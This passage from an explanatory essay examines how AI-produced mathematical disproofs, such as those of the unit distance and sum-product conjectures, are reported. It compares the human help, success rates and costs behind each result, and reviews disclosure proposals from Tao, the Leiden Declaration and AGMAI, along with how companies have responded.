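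The models in the other attempts Huang describes received different amounts of help. Alpöge announced that an agent based on Claude Mythos had disproved the sum-product conjecture autonomously. Bubeck published a GPT-5.5 Pro transcript in which the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the model the unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach.

| Attempt | Help given to the model | Outcome | Cost |
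|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, GPT-5.5 | People picked the promising approaches | Disproof, according to Brown | Not reported |
| Unit distance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No internet; prompt not described | Draft with the same central structure | Not reported |
| Sum-product, Claude Mythos | Described as autonomous | Disproof | Not reported |
| Sum-product, GPT-5.5 Pro with Alexeev | A closely related proof and an instruction to copy its approach | Disproof | Not reported |
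| Sum-product, GPT-5.5 Pro with Huang | An assurance that the disproof exists | Seven disproofs in eight trials | About $24 per trial |

Only Huang reports a success rate. With eight trials, the 95% range for that rate is about 47% to 99.7%, so someone using the same prompts and model could reasonably expect to succeed within a few attempts. Huang also released the code, intermediate outputs and proofs, so others can repeat the experiment for as long as OpenAI sells that version of the model.

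The high rate applies to one theorem. Huang's prompts would work for other problems, but GPT-5.5 solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, which required proofs in Lean. A result that is easy to repeat can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will perform on other problems.

### Why a second search is easier

Someone who repeats a search spends no compute on problems that the system can't solve, and usually also knows whether the conjecture is true. Knowing this halves the compute needed by a laboratory that would otherwise divide its attempts equally between proof and disproof. The saving was larger for the unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians wrongly believed. A laboratory that shared this belief and spent only a tenth of its attempts on a disproof would have saved nine tenths of its compute by knowing the answer.

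A hint about the method can save far more. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the companion paper by outside mathematicians, Gowers asks how complex a proof AI can find compared with those people can find, and begins to sketch a sequence of hints that could lead someone to the disproof. If a search has to explore ten directions that look equally promising at every step, a hint that identifies the right direction at one step divides the remaining work by ten, and three such hints divide it by a thousand.

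This also makes it hard to say how much help a model received. "Try algebraic number theory" is a short prompt that takes almost no compute to read, but an expert may need years to learn that it is the right advice.

Newer models also make later reruns cheaper. Brown estimated that the cost of disproving the unit distance conjecture falls 10- to 100-fold with each new model release. He gave no data, and his rate is much faster than the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that researchers have measured on benchmarks. If a future model disproves the conjecture for $1, part of the saving may come from better reasoning. But its training data will probably include the published disproof, in which case the $1 would mostly pay for recalling that disproof.

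### What announcements leave out

In an August 2026 essay, Tao wrote that reports of AI results often do not disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human guidance, the compute spent, or how much the problem overlaps with earlier literature. He also described a severe reporting bias in which "successes are announced and failures are not". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom and Adamczewski adopted Tao's points and added that companies do not systematically compare different models on the same problems.

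When a company leaves out any of Tao's four items, its success may be due more to luck, expert help, a huge search or earlier papers than to the model. Without a comparison across models, nobody knows whether the newest model was needed. Huang's trials, for example, show that a model on sale in April could have disproved the sum-product conjecture before people did.

Bloom and Adamczewski argue that a controlled test like theirs deals with all of these except overlap. To address overlap, they use open problems, which have no complete solution for a model to copy. A model can still succeed by combining known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and experts can need considerable time to judge how new the combination is.

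The number of attempts is hard to report because laboratories have to decide what counts as one. Suppose a laboratory starts 20 runs, and four succeed, ten fail and six crash. Its success rate is 20% if it counts the crashes and 29% if it leaves them out. *From Solvers to Research* cites audits which found that many evaluations of AI agents omit failed, crashed or skipped runs, and that a different counting rule can change scores materially.

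The same survey, whose senior authors include Tao, has a seven-part checklist for research results. It covers the exact problem and its formal statement; what the checker verified; the models, prompts and compute; every target attempted; the released files; the human contribution; and the search for earlier work. The survey recommends keeping the exact prompts, full transcripts, tool outputs and unsuccessful branches where lawful and practical. Other researchers could use these records to study the search, but they would still need the model to run it again.

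### The rules mathematicians have proposed

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. It leaves the section's exact form open, so a paper could satisfy the request by reporting only the successful run.

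Alper, Barany and colleagues also criticize companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information scientists need to evaluate them. They want collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another.

More specific rules came from AGMAI, an advisory group whose nine members include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

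AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on September 29, 2026. The recommendations divide results by whether a person understands them. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual.

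If nobody yet understands a result, AGMAI wants the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. The company should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. When it releases many results at once, it should state how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

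These rules would greatly improve most of the announcements from 2026, but readers still would not learn the number of attempts at each problem, only the success rate. They would also see the cost of each released result without the cost of the failures, so they could not calculate an expected cost per solved problem. AGMAI's explicit request for prompts and costs applies only to results that nobody understands. A mathematician who has mastered an AI-generated proof could therefore follow the group's advice without reporting what the proof cost, although the disclosure section that Alper, Barany and colleagues recommend would cover it.

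AGMAI would prefer companies not to use unreleased models on advanced mathematical problems at all. That would solve much of the problem of repeating results, since outsiders could run the same model, but a company would have to keep its strongest systems out of research until it was ready to sell them.

### How companies have responded

OpenAI has cooperated in part. On September 21, it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems and that its staff were discussing how best to inform mathematicians. Shaw (2026) reports in *Openai Mathematics release spans 722 manuscripts across 372 families* that two weeks later OpenAI released 372 groups of results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of compute and figures on the number of problems attempted.

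This was far more than OpenAI had disclosed about the unit distance disproof in May. AGMAI had asked for a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI put the papers in a GitHub repository while it looked for a community-run alternative. The company promised better citations and exposition in future releases, but the statement that Shaw quotes contains no promise about costs or failed attempts.

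Other companies also disclose more for some results than for others. In August, Anthropic gave a token count for its improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function, but in November it gave none for its result on the Riemann hypothesis, although AGMAI's recommendations were already public.

Companies have competitive and security reasons to withhold information. Competitors can use token counts, times and numbers of agents to estimate how fast a model runs and what it costs to serve. They could also use a full record of its reasoning to train a rival model, and when OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but the prompts and scaffold that Anthropic's researcher used against it might help someone else attack a cipher that protects real messages.

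Repeating runs also takes time and chips from other work. Brown said that OpenAI encourages staff to focus on building better models rather than finding the limits of current ones on open problems. Disproving the same conjecture many times has little value to the company.

These reasons justify withholding some kinds of information much more than others. Full transcripts may help a competitor, but the number of problems a model tried and failed to solve reveals almost nothing about how the model works. AGMAI accepts a summary of the reasoning. A company can also let outsiders test a model under confidentiality, as OpenAI did when it let Epoch AI test Astra before its release.

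Companies can also reply that readers can accept a checked proof without knowing how it was produced. Mathematicians do not normally publish their abandoned drafts or count their hours. The reply is correct as a defense of the theorem.

But companies that announce a theorem usually also use it to show what their models can do. Alper, Barany and colleagues consider this misleading when a few mathematical tasks are taken as evidence of general reasoning ability. A company can reasonably leave out the cost if it wants credit only for the theorem, but if it advertises a low cost, it should also report the failures.

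### What to report

A company could report most of the items in the table without revealing how its model works. The table pairs each item with the conclusion it would let readers draw.

| What to report | What readers can then work out |
|---|---|
| The exact theorem, the proof files and the version of the checker | Whether the result is correct |
| The model version, settings, tools, scaffold and prompts | How to repeat the search, if they have access to the model |
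| Every human hint, including whether the model knew the answer | How much of the search the model did itself |
| All attempts at the problem, with failures and crashes | How likely another attempt is to succeed |
| All problems tried, and how the company chose them | The success rate to expect on similar problems |
| Tokens and other computing for every attempt, with the price list and its date | The expected cost per solved problem |
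| Elapsed time and the number of agents at each stage | How much of the speed came from running many copies at once |
| The end date of the training data, and a search for earlier work | Whether the model could have copied the solution |
| Results from older models with the same budget and scaffold | Whether the new model made the difference |
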